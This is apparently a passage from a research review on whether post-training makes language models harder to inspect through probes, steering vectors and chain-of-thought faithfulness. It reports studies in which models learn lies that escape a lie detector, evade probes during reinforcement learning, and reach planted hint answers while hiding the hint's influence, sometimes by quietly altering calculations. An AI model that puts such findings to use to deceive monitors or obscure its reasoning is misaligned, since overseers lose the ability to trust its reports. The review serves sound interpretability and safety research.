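| DPO, one probe chooses pairs | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
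| DPO, ten probes choose pairs | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| SFT, no penalty | 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| SFT, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| SFT, penalties from ten probes | 35% | 0.943 | 0.957 |

DPO preserved the signal better with probe-chosen pairs than with classifier-chosen pairs, the opposite of what people worried about gaming would expect. SFT showed no such advantage. The probe used in the penalty became somewhat less accurate, with an AUC of 0.942 against 0.974 without the penalty, but new probes worked as well as before. The penalty also reduced toxic replies by only three in a hundred.

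Taken at face value, the first row is the clearest sign that ordinary DPO can make a behaviour harder to read, because the classifier run did not involve probes. But the experiment was small. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition once and measured toxicity on 100 replies. If the AUCs come from the same replies, the 0.770 is based on 11 toxic ones and has a margin of error of roughly 0.17 either way. The new probes may also have been trained on fewer toxic examples, because the model now produced fewer. The earlier probes scored 0.866 on the same model, so it must still have contained a direction at least that good, which the new probes did not find.

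Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO with probe-chosen pairs gives the model an incentive to keep the features that distinguish the two answers, but the DPO loss itself contains no such incentive. Perhaps the probe picks pairs that differ strongly in what it measures, and training on these pairs reinforces the distinction as a by-product. Wehner and Fritz haven't tested either explanation. They also can't tell whether the training removed the toxic processing or left it in place and only made the replies more polite. The second possibility is realistic, since GPT-2 could still produce toxic text after DPO in Lee and colleagues' study.

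### Lie detectors in preference training

Lies are harder to recognise in a model's output than toxicity. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a setting in which lying is rewarded unless it is detected. They wrote about 65,000 conversations, each with one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one example, a finance chief asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened, and the assistant either admits or denies a fault recorded in its notes. A logistic-regression probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fitted on 5 percent of the data, flagged suspected lies.

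Simulated raters then chose between the answers. A truthful answer was worth 1 point, a lie that the detector missed 2, and a lie that it caught −1. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the raters preferred an undetected lie to the truth with a probability of

e² / (e² + e¹) = 0.73

and seldom preferred a detected one. Cundy and Gleave trained models on these choices with DPO and with GRPO, and used GPT-4o to count how many of the resulting answers were deceptive.

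DPO kept deception below 25 percent at realistic detection rates. With GRPO, 8 percent of the model's answers were deceptive when the detector caught 95 percent of lies, but 93 percent were deceptive when it caught 57 percent, and nearly all of those lies escaped the detector. The shift from mostly honest to mostly deceptive answers happened at a detection rate of around 70 to 75 percent. A strong penalty for moving away from the starting model's output probabilities also kept answers honest under GRPO, even with a detector that caught only about 70 percent of lies.

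Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. GRPO has the model write many answers and scores each one, so the model can learn which lies the detector misses. DPO trains the model on one fixed pair of answers per prompt, so the model mostly learns how often raters prefer lies in general. DPO is safer here because it is worse at exploiting the detector.

These results are weaker evidence about inspectability than they seem. Cundy and Gleave always ran the detector on the original model's activations as it processed the new model's answers. GRPO therefore trained the new model to write lies that the detector missed in the original model's activations, and nobody checked whether the lies were visible in the activations of the model that wrote them. Many of these lies still scored well above truthful answers, just below the threshold used in training, so a lower threshold would have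 caught many of them but raised more false alarms. The experiment also assumed that raters prefer the lies, and real raters may like them less.

Other work raises the same concern about reinforcement learning in general. Wehner and Fritz cite a study by Gupta and Jenner in which models learned to evade ordinary linear probes during reinforcement learning, while probes with a more robust design kept working. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, *The Obfuscation Atlas*, for the claim that RLVR can make probes worse at detection even when behaviour appears to improve.

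Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* also tracks a version of Olmo 3 7B through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's accuracy at recalling items from a long prompt fell from 59 to 51 percent, but refitted probes showed no trend. The lack of a trend doesn't prove that the information stayed constant, and the code training didn't reward the model for hiding it.

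## Are chat models easier or harder to steer than base models?

Steering, unlike probing, can show that a direction influences a model's behaviour rather than just correlating with it. *AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) gives this as a reason to prefer interventions to probes. If a model becomes harder to steer after tuning, researchers may therefore no longer be able to find the directions that drive its answers, but they would first need to rule out other explanations.

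### What success and failure can mean

Successfully steering a model doesn't show that anyone can read what it is doing. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) steered models towards simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, and tried to read the answers with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, steering at layer 4 produced the right capital 88 percent of the time. Without steering, the lens placed the right capital among its top ten tokens at most 5.6 percent of the time at any layer.

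Steering succeeded but reading failed in ten of the 72 combinations of task and model. A small neural network, trained as a more powerful decoder, recovered the information in five of those ten. Tuning had no consistent effect on the number of such cases, which fell from four to one in Llama but rose from zero to two in Gemma and from zero to three in Mistral.

Steering can also fail because the vector is poor, even if the model is easy to steer. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) keeps the intervention fixed in three chat models and changes only the activations used to compute the vector, which substantially changes how often steering succeeds. The useful activations represent what the model is about to do rather than what the text already contains. Base and chat models may form this representation at different tokens, so a method of computing the vector that works for one can produce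 a poor vector in the other.

### Task vectors improve with tuning

Nadaf's vectors are **function vectors**, which make a model carry out a task when the prompt neither describes the task nor gives examples of it. For each task, he computed a difference-in-means direction at the last token between prompts with correct worked examples and prompts without any. He then added this direction at various layers and strengths while the model processed a prompt without examples. The table shows the chat model's best steered accuracy minus the base model's, with accuracy measured from 0 to 1.

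| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First letter of a word | +0.42 | +0.14 | +0.15 |
| Colour of an object | +0.36 | +0.05 | +0.11 |
| Synonym | +0.27 | +0.24 | +0.23 |
| Past tense | +0.05 | +0.03 | +0.07 |
| English to Spanish | +0.05 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| Average of 12 tasks | +0.21 | +0.09 | +0.07 |

Some tasks had little room to improve. Gemma's base model, for example, already formed plurals almost perfectly when steered.

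These figures compare accuracy after steering, not how much steering improved it. A chat model that was already better at a task would score higher even if the vector helped both models equally. This is plausible here, because accuracy without steering correlated strongly with accuracy under steering (0.72 to 0.87, depending on the model). Nadaf concludes that function vectors redirect abilities a model already has. The gains from tuning may therefore reflect ability as much as steerability.

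Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, built function vectors from written instructions instead of examples:

1. The model reads an instruction, such as to map a country to its capital, followed by a question. The researchers record the average output of every attention head at the last token.
2. They replace the instruction with uninformative text and put back the recorded output of one head at a time. A head gets a high score if this makes the right answer more probable.
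3. They add up the recorded outputs of the 20 heads with the highest scores. The sum is the vector, which they insert about a third of the way through the network while the model reads the question alone.

Steering with these vectors raised accuracy from below 20 percent to above 50 percent in the best models. The vectors worked much better in chat models than in base models. In OLMo 2 7B, they improved after SFT and again after DPO, but the final reinforcement learning made little difference. By contrast, vectors built from examples already worked in the base model.

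Davidson and colleagues then inserted the chat models' instruction vectors into the corresponding base models. In three base models, accuracy was close to that of the chat models with the same vectors. In the Llama 3.2 models, the vectors had little effect or slightly lowered accuracy. So at least some base models can act on a good instruction vector but don't produce one when they read an instruction. Tuning seems to have improved how models produce the vector more than how they respond to it.

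### Truth directions carry over

Comparing each model under its own vector mixes these two things together. Using one vector on several models separates them, and Du and colleagues did this for truth. They gave Llama-3.1-8B two true and two false example statements with verdicts, then used the truth direction to flip its verdict on a new one. For false statements, they measured

effect = (d_after − d_before) / (1 − d_before)

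where d is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". If steering moves d from −0.8 to 0.64, the effect is 1.44/1.8, or 0.8. A complete reversal to certainty would score 1.

Steering the base model with its own direction had an average effect of 0.74 across six sets of statements. The same direction had an average effect of 0.82 in the SFT model and 0.78 in the Instruct model, slightly more than those models' own directions, which averaged 0.80 and 0.76. The effects of the base direction and the model's own direction differed by at most 0.04 on any set. For this kind of judgment, the base model's direction still worked after post-training, and the models were about as responsive to it as before. This agrees with how well truth probes transferred between the same models.

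The four worked examples help make the comparison fair, since they show even a base model what kind of answer to give. But the task is narrow, and a direction that flips a one-word verdict might not make a model more truthful in conversation.

### Honesty steering in Olmo 3

The main evidence that instruction tuning makes models harder to steer comes from Clark's tests on Olmo 3 7B. Clark trained a small adapter that rotates and rescales parts of the model's weights, rather than adding a fixed vector. The training data was 800 pairs of prompts that ended before the model's answer. The two prompts in each pair differed only in whether they told the model it was honest or dishonest. The adapter learned to shift the activations one way at a setting of +1 and the opposite way at −1.

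Clark then asked for yes-or-no answers to 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas, in which honesty competes with things like loyalty or self-interest. Another 40 questions, on matters such as arithmetic and favourite colours, served as controls. The score, called Steering F1, starts from the net number of honesty answers that flipped in the intended direction:

net = max(0, intended flips − opposite flips)

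P = net / (net + flips on control questions), R = net / number of honesty questions

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose steering flips 8 of 100 honesty answers as intended and 2 the other way, and flips 6 control answers. That leaves a net 6 intended flips, so precision (P) is 0.5, recall (R) is 0.06 and F1 is about 0.11, or 11 on the 100-point scale that Clark uses. The published score also weights flips by how confident the model was beforehand and penalises weak shifts in probability.

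| Olmo 3 7B checkpoint | Steering F1 | Honesty answers that flipped | Flips in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.0 | – | – |
| Instruct, after SFT | 1.8 | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 0.6 | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| Instruct, final | 0.3 | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Think, after SFT | 4.2 | 9.6% | 0.5% |
| Think, after DPO | 1.2 | 3.6% | 1.0% |
| Think, final | 6.4 | 14.5% | 0.8% |

All these scores are very low. The same method reached 31.2 on the much smaller Gemma 3 1B, and even there it flipped 47 percent of the control answers. Clark reports that scores typically vary by 5 to 7 points between training runs that differ only in their random starting point, more than most of the gaps in the table. Scores near zero may vary less, since some weakened versions of the method that scored between 1 and 2 on Gemma varied by only 0.5 to 1.7. But the fall from 1.8 to 0.3 is still weak evidence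 for a general claim about chat models.

Clark argues that safety training gives the Instruct branch filters near the output that block changes of persona, while training on reasoning keeps the model's internal structure flexible. But the two branches' training overlaps more than this explanation suggests. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), they draw on the same pool of prompts for DPO and go through the same reinforcement-learning stage. The Instruct branch also started from Think's SFT checkpoint, so its score of 1.8 already reflects a fall from 4.2.

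The base model's score of zero is the least informative result. A chat model treats "You are dishonest" as an instruction about how to answer, but a base model may treat it as just another sentence. In that case, the activations for the two prompts reflect different wording but no difference in what the model is about to do, so the adapter has nothing useful to learn. A model that doesn't follow instructions also may not give a meaningful yes or no to the test questions. And because the formula turns any negative net into zero, a model that never reacts gets the same score as one that reacts in the wrong direction. Clark also suggests that the base model's failure to follow instructions may explain the result.

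### The Olmo 3 base model can be steered

With prompts suited to a base model, the zero disappears. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, steered the same Olmo 3 base model towards being evil, sycophantic, impolite or humorous. Instead of telling the model what to be, they described a character called Alex and asked what Alex would do, for instance after finding a neighbour's wallet. They kept only coherent replies that showed the intended trait, and subtracted the average activation over replies with the opposite trait. To steer, they computed

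h′ = h + c · μ · v/‖v‖

where μ is the typical length of an activation in the model that receives the vector. This makes the push the same fraction of the activation in every model, so a vector can't fail merely because the model it came from had shorter activations.

A judge model then scored the replies for the trait from 0 to 100. The table shows how much steering changed the score when each checkpoint received its own vector. For each trait, the layer and strength were the same across checkpoints.

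| Trait | Base | SFT | DPO | Final Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impolite | +38.1 | +2.5 | +17.8 | +20.6 |
| Humorous | +5.3 | +23.3 | +11.0 | +8.6 |

Tuning made the model harder to steer towards rudeness and easier towards humour. Using Alex as a device doesn't seem critical. For the evil trait, vectors from descriptions, dialogues and stories all raised the base model's score by about 10 to 13 points on average.

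Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that preference training causes most of the suppression, but their results for rudeness contradict this. Its steering effect nearly disappeared after SFT and partly returned after DPO. They suggest that polite example answers caused the drop at SFT, which is plausible but doesn't explain the recovery.

The evidence on the evil trait is better because base-model vectors were also applied to the later checkpoints. Vectors from the last four pretraining checkpoints sampled had an average effect of 22 points in the SFT model, 10 after DPO and 8 in the final model. The vectors were the same each time, so the effect shrank because the model had become less responsive to them, not because the vectors were worse.

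Vectors from the base model still had some effect on the Instruct model. Those from the final base model raised the Instruct model's scores by 11.3 points for evil, 9.6 for impoliteness and 7.1 for sycophancy, but only 1.2 for humour. The Instruct model's own humour vector raised its score by 8.6 points at the same layer and strength. Moskvoretskii and colleagues stress that persona vectors form within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining and remain effective after tuning. That holds for sycophancy, where the earliest vector raised the Instruct model's score by 4.7 points. The earliest vectors for the other three traits each raised the score by less than 1 point, and the one for evil by only 0.09.

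In Apertus 8B, the loss also depended on the trait. The base model's vectors raised the tuned model's scores by 30 points for sycophancy and 29 for impoliteness, but only 4.5 for evil.

### Steering with and against training

Differences in what the vectors push the model to do explain much of the conflict between these findings. Nadaf's and Davidson's vectors push it towards correct answers to simple tasks, which training also rewards, while the evil vector pushes it towards behaviour that preference training penalises. DPO improved the instruction vectors in OLMo 2 and weakened the evil ones in Olmo 3, so its effect on steerability is not uniform.

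Preference training can make a model's answers harder to flip with a steering vector even if the vector works exactly as before. Suppose the log-odds of a harmful answer are −1 before training and −4 afterwards, and steering adds 2 in both cases. Before training, steering raises the probability of the harmful answer from 27 to 73 percent, which flips the answer. After training, it raises the probability from 2 to 12 percent, and the answer stays the same. A test that counts flips would record a complete loss of steerability, even though the vector shifts the log-odds by the same amount and remains just as useful for inspection.

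This problem can affect both Clark's score and the persona ratings, because they measure changes in visible behaviour. Du and colleagues' measure is less affected because it divides by the distance left to go, and they found almost no change in truth steering. Reporting the shift in log-odds alongside the number of flips would show how much of a decline is due to the starting point. Later layers might also counteract the push, which would shrink the shift itself.

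Steering toward a trained value, such as honesty, can work well in chat models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) used malicious system prompts to make models dishonest, then steered them back to honesty. A single honesty direction from the aligned model also raised scores on MASK, an honesty benchmark, and restored honesty in a model where other fine-tuning had caused broader misbehaviour.

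Resistance alone does not explain Clark's low scores, however. In 500 runs on several models, Clark compared how hard it was to steer each answer towards honesty and away from it. The same direction was harder across random starting points for only 8 percent of the questions, so most of the apparent resistance came from chance in training the adapter. Clark's Olmo 3 Think results also suggest that the adapter did not isolate honesty. Moving the adapter from −1 to +1 shifted the honesty answers by 0.8 units of log-odds, but the arithmetic controls by 1.0 and the preference controls by 1.6.

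Models may simply be hard to steer on the dilemmas. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) finds that activation steering can match or beat prompting for broad behaviours, but falls well behind as the requested behaviour becomes more specific. Choosing honesty over loyalty in a particular situation is a much more specific behaviour than forming a plural.

### What makes a steering vector reliable

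Even within one chat model, some behaviours are far easier to steer than others. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested 36 behaviours on Llama-2-7B-chat, using questions with two possible answers. For each behaviour, they built a difference-in-means vector from 250 examples and tested it on 500 others, measuring how much it changed the gap between the scores (logits) the model gives the two answers. On average, steering shifted this gap in the intended direction, but for about a third of the examples the gap moved the wrong way. That share ranged from 3 percent for the easiest behaviour to 50 percent for the hardest.

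Two properties of the examples predicted success. One is how well they agree on a direction. Each example i gives a pair of activations, aᵢ⁺ with the desired answer and aᵢ⁻ with the other, and the steering vector s is the average of their differences. The agreement is

cos(aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻, s)

If two examples in a two-dimensional space have differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1), the average is (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine of 0.95 with it. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the cosines are only 0.32. The second average can still be added as a vector, but it isn't close to the direction of either example's difference.

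The other property is separation, measured by projecting all the activations onto the line between the two averages. Steering worked best when the positive and negative examples formed tight clusters with no overlap. Both properties were associated with larger effects and fewer answers moving the wrong way. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), argues that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

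Similarity between finished vectors is much less useful. Braun and colleagues made vectors for the same behaviour with seven kinds of prompt. The vectors worked about equally well, although their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Nadaf likewise found that, after controlling for the task, the similarity of two vectors explained at most another 1.1 percent of the variation in how well one transferred to the other's prompt. A large angle between a base model's vector and a chat model's is therefore weak evidence that either vector will fail in the other model.

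The examples used to build a steering vector also matter. *Genesis Steering* (2026) reports that safety data used to train Tülu 3 8B, a chat model built on Llama, gives stronger vectors than the outside datasets it was compared with. The proposed explanation is that a model's own fine-tuning data shaped the behaviour being steered. But the Tülu data also worked best on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was never trained on it, so the data may simply be better suited to steering.

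Braun and colleagues did not test a base model, so they can't say whether tuning changes agreement or separation. In Tsatsos's study, safe and unsafe prompts were usually further apart in the chat models, which suggests that tuning may increase separation for harmful requests. Researchers can compute both properties from the examples alone. By comparing a base model with its chat version, they could check whether a weak steering result was predictable from the vector's examples before attributing it to the model's resistance.

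## Does written reasoning become less faithful from base to chat model?

Probing and steering require access to a model's activations, which most users of a chat model don't have. But they can read its output, which may include a chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning the model writes before its answer. Reading the CoT is the easiest way to inspect a model, but it works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning it describes what determined the answer.

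### Three tests of faithfulness

Researchers can't directly observe what caused a model's answer, so they change something and check how the model responds. In a **hint test**, they ask a question with and without a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint. Usually a second model reads the reasoning and judges whether it does. A hint test can reveal that the reasoning omits a known influence, but not whether the rest of the reasoning is accurate.

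In a **truncation test**, researchers cut the reasoning off after one sentence, then after two, and so on, and have the model answer immediately each time. If the answer never changes, the reasoning probably didn't produce it. The reasoning could still be an accurate account, though, because a model that can answer an easy question immediately may also explain it correctly.

Researchers can also replace one sentence of the reasoning with a wrong version and let the model continue from there. If the final answer changes, the answer depends on the reasoning. If it doesn't change, the answer may not depend on the reasoning, or the model may have corrected the mistake.

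*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes causal faithfulness, where the answer depends on the reasoning, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation reflects how the model decided. A model can have one without the other. Suppose the prompt hints that the answer is B, and the model alters a calculation until the result is B. Cutting the calculation short would change the answer, so the model would pass the truncation test, but the calculation would mislead readers about why the model chose B.

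Reasoning that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, gave three small chat models three kinds of hint. In at least 80 percent of the cases where a hint changed the answer, the reasoning didn't mention it. Yet this reasoning often affected the answer. In one setting, replacing the reasoning with three dots changed 60 percent of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's answers.

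They also sampled many answers to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k hint-following samples mentions the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of samples that follow the hint, c is the number of those that mention it, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 4 of 32 samples mention the hint, the value is 0.125 for one sample and about 0.70 for eight. With the professor's hint, Gemma 3 4B came close to 0.9 at 16 samples. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that much of the failure to mention the hint is due to incomplete written reasoning. But the value must rise with k if any sample mentions the hint, and someone monitoring a model normally sees only one sample. When the hint was in metadata attached to the question, extra samples made little difference, which suggests that the models hardly ever mentioned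 it.

### Early results and a warning about base models

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) truncated the written reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter RLHF model and, separately, inserted mistakes into it. The table gives results for four of their eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Both dependence scores would be 0 if the model always gave its original answer, wherever the researchers cut the reasoning or inserted a mistake.

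| Questions | Dependence, truncation | Dependence, inserted mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Writing out the reasoning changed the model's answer to more than 60 percent of the algebra questions but less than 10 percent of the easy science questions. On most tasks, larger models also depended less on their written reasoning, probably because they could already answer without it. This complicates comparisons between base and chat models, because if tuning makes a model better at answering directly, its dependence score may fall even though its explanations are no less accurate.

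Lanham and colleagues warned that their results might not apply to base models. A base model continues the text so far, including its own reasoning, so it may depend on that reasoning more than a model trained on human judgments of its answers does.

*On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2024) reports that faithfulness fell on average across four datasets, more so in smaller models, after Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were fine-tuned on medical, common-sense and mathematics questions. The paper calls the original models pre-trained, but all three were already chat models, so this result does not measure the change from base to chat model. Except in mathematics, the training examples contained answers without reasoning, which could teach a model to settle on an answer before it writes anything, whereas ordinary instruction tuning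 usually includes many worked answers.

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, tested the prediction more directly on Mistral 7B and the SFT and DPO models made from it. They gave all three the same four worked examples, then replaced each model's reasoning with randomised reasoning and measured

relative effect = fall in accuracy / largest possible fall

A fall from 80 to 20 percent would give an effect of 75 percent. Averaged over six tasks, the effect was 39.9 percent in the base model, 32.4 percent after SFT and 30.1 percent after DPO. The study's text gives 13.8 percent for DPO, but the six values in its table average 30.1 percent. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) earlier reported that DPO weakened the same link.

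The direction of the change fits Lanham and colleagues' prediction, but the evidence is weak. Most of the decline after SFT comes from one logic task, where the effect dropped from 32 percent to zero. Most of the decline after DPO comes from multiplication, where the effect dropped from 92 to 60 percent. That 60 percent was not statistically significant, so the DPO model probably got very few multiplications right. The three models averaged only about 30 percent accuracy.

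### Hint-following in Olmo 3 at each stage

In July 2026, Arav Dhoot of Columbia University published the most detailed comparison of training stages so far. He tested four public Olmo 3 checkpoints: the base model and the versions after SFT, DPO and RLVR. He ran 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, 20 times each on every checkpoint. He placed a hint above each question, in the form of a metadata block with a success rate of 0.73 and an answer tag containing a wrong letter. He then used Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether the reasoning mentioned the hint.

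Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) report in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* that the tuned checkpoints belong to the Think branch and that the final one has 32 billion parameters. The researchers kept questions that all four checkpoints answered correctly at least half the time, then chose the 100 that were hardest for the tuned ones.

Dhoot reports how often a model gives the planted answer and, among those runs, how often its reasoning hides the influence of the hint, which he calls concealment. He also had the models answer without reasoning. The last column of the table gives the rate of planted answers with reasoning minus the rate without it, so a negative number means that reasoning made the planted answer less common.

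| Checkpoint | Runs that follow the hint | Concealment | With reasoning minus without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | about 1 in 10 | highest of the four | −0.08 |
| SFT | nearly twice as many | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| DPO | slightly fewer than after SFT | above 0.5 | +0.02 |
| RLVR | fewest of the four | about the same as after DPO | −0.13 |

Dhoot's post labels the last column an "unfaithfulness delta", while the later paper calls it a comparison of net hint-following. All the differences except DPO's are statistically significant. Dhoot reads the +0.02 as evidence that the DPO model uses its reasoning to justify the hint, but it shows only that reasoning no longer helped.

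After SFT, in about 49 percent of cases, the model worked out the correct answer, noted that it conflicted with the metadata, and gave the planted answer anyway. After DPO, it often reached the planted answer through what looked like ordinary work. In 42 percent of cases it changed a constant, dropped a minus sign or altered a step of arithmetic, and in 63 percent it reinterpreted the question to make the planted answer correct (some did both). After RLVR, in 72 percent of cases, it cited other parts of the metadata, such as the success rate, instead of the answer tag. Claude estimated these percentages, and they agreed with Dhoot's own reading of the transcripts.

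### Why the base model's rate is misleading

Taken literally, the concealment column shows that the base model hides the most and that tuning makes reasoning more honest. But Dhoot examined the base model's concealing runs and found three kinds of failure:

- In 85 percent, the text ran on for tens of thousands of characters, often repeating the question without discussing the metadata.
- In 9 percent, the model answered first and wrote its reasoning afterwards.
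- In 6 percent, it gave the planted letter with no reasoning at all.

These add up to 100 percent, so there were no runs in which the base model reasoned to the planted answer without mentioning the hint. The judge counted not mentioning the hint as concealment even when a run contained no usable reasoning.

Some of the hint-following may also be accidental. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so a model that ends a rambling text with a random letter would pick the planted one about a tenth of the time. Dhoot and colleagues correct for this by subtracting how often a model chooses that option without a hint. If 12 percent of runs give the planted answer without mentioning the hint, and 5 percent give it when there is no hint, the excess is 7 points. Even so, they call the base model's result confounded and weak evidence.

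The prompt is another problem. Dhoot presented the questions to the base model as a document of worked solutions. The example he prints has no metadata, so its reasoning mentions none. A base model that copies this pattern closely will not mention the tag either.

Any hint test of base and chat models can run into these problems. Reporting how many runs contain reasoning that comes before the answer and ends properly would show whether the rates are comparable. Examples that include metadata, some with a comment on it and some without, would show how much the prompt determines the result.

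### What changed after DPO

The comparison between SFT and DPO is cleaner, because both checkpoints write proper reasoning in the same format. But the rise in concealment doesn't have to mean that the model stopped mentioning hints it would once have mentioned. Suppose that after SFT, 100 runs follow the hint and 43 of them don't mention it. If DPO stops 15 of the other 57 from following the hint, concealment rises from 43 to 51 percent, because those same 43 are now among only 85 runs that follow it.

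The share of runs that silently follow the hint may hardly have changed either. It is about 8 percent in both cases, whether 19 percent of runs follow the hint and 43 percent of those are silent, or 16 percent follow it and 53 percent of those are silent. Only the 43 percent is Dhoot's exact figure. The transcripts are better evidence of a real change than the rates, because altering constants and reinterpreting questions is a different kind of reasoning from openly giving in to the hint, as the model did after SFT.

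That openness may come from the training data. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, SFT for the 7B Think model used about 2.3 million reasoning examples from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. If the 32B model learned from similar data, it may have copied those models' tendency to comment on everything they detect. The DPO stage used different data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the examples.

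Judge errors probably matter less if they are random. In Zaman and Srivastava's study, a different judge model agreed with human labels 80 percent of the time. If a judge errs 20 percent of the time in each direction, a true concealment rate of 0.40 appears as 0.44 and one of 0.60 appears as 0.56, so the errors shrink differences rather than create them. A judge that is less accurate on one style of reasoning than another is a bigger problem. After RLVR, for instance, the model often cited the success rate but not the answer tag, and it is unclear whether that counts as admitting the hint.

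Measured faithfulness also depends on which text is examined. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0 percent of its thinking traces but in none of its final answers. Dhoot's results concern reasoning models, and someone who reads only an ordinary chat model's replies might find quite different results.

Dhoot repeated the experiment on 60 questions from GPQA, a harder science exam, with ten runs each, and got noisier results in the same direction. Both experiments used the same model family and hints that a model can copy without reasoning. When Dhoot and colleagues gave eleven finished models hints that required a calculation, silent following fell close to the rate without a hint in most of the models. The increase after DPO may therefore not extend to influences that a model has to work out in writing.

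*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) also identifies DPO as the largest single contributor, but to a different problem, in which models silently override the task. In a controlled training run, SFT opened a gap of 8.7 percentage points and DPO added another 11.5. Reinforcement learning did not close the gap in any model family tested. These results make it more plausible that DPO affects openness, but they aren't a second measurement of whether written reasoning is faithful.

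### Studies that find no general decline

Siegel and colleagues compared 34 pairs of base and chat models, the broadest such comparison. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed and whether its explanation mentioned the word. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged that a text neither supported nor contradicted the claim that a teacher wanted her class to enjoy a field trip. When "enjoy" was changed to "exultantly enjoy", the model answered that the text contradicted the claim, and its explanation mentioned "exultantly". In another case, adding "greyish" to a description of a building changed the answer, but the explanation didn't mention the word.

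An explanation that repeats the whole question would always mention the inserted word, so the researchers also counted how often explanations mention words that had no effect. Chat models did best on a dataset of common-sense questions, and base models did best on one that asks whether one sentence follows from another. Length accounts for part of this difference, because longer explanations mention more words, whether or not those words had an effect. The base models imitated explanations written by people, which were longer than the chat models' own on the first dataset and shorter on the second. Tuning made length easier to control, but it didn't clearly help models mention the words that mattered and leave out the rest.

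This comparison avoids some of the problems with Dhoot's base model because every model received ten worked examples. Its weakness is that the inserted words are harmless, so a model has no reason to leave them out of its explanation. Siegel and colleagues note that explanations may look faithful on such tasks only because the most plausible explanation is also the correct one.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that explanations improve during post-training in Olmo 3, the same family that Dhoot studied. They reason that a good explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease, for example, and explain its answer. Other models then predict its verdict on a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The score is

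(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 0.3.

The score rose through post-training in the 7B and 32B models, in both the Instruct and Think branches. It reached 34.3 percent in a version of the 32B Think model with extra reinforcement learning. The score fell only at Instruct SFT, where it dropped below the Think SFT checkpoint. Part of the rise may come from more consistent behaviour. Base models may well be less consistent, and a model that answers the same question differently each time is hard to predict even with an accurate explanation.

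Both results could be right if post-training improves explanations of ordinary considerations, such as a patient's age, but makes a model less likely to mention something it isn't supposed to use, such as a leaked answer. Mayne and colleagues' results from 18 tuned models give this idea mixed support. Explanations were least useful on moral dilemmas, scoring 6.0 percent, compared with 42.8 percent on diabetes. But in predictions of people's income, the features most often behind misleading explanations were education and occupation, while race and sex made no difference. If training had mainly taught models to hide considerations that people disapprove of, race and sex should have been behind misleading explanations more often.

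## Which rewards make written reasoning less informative?

Comparing checkpoints can show when a model's written reasoning changed, but not why, because each training stage combines an algorithm, a set of examples and a reward. To isolate the reward's effect, researchers vary it and hold the rest fixed. Most measure **monitorability**, which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. The monitor is usually a second language model that reads the reasoning.

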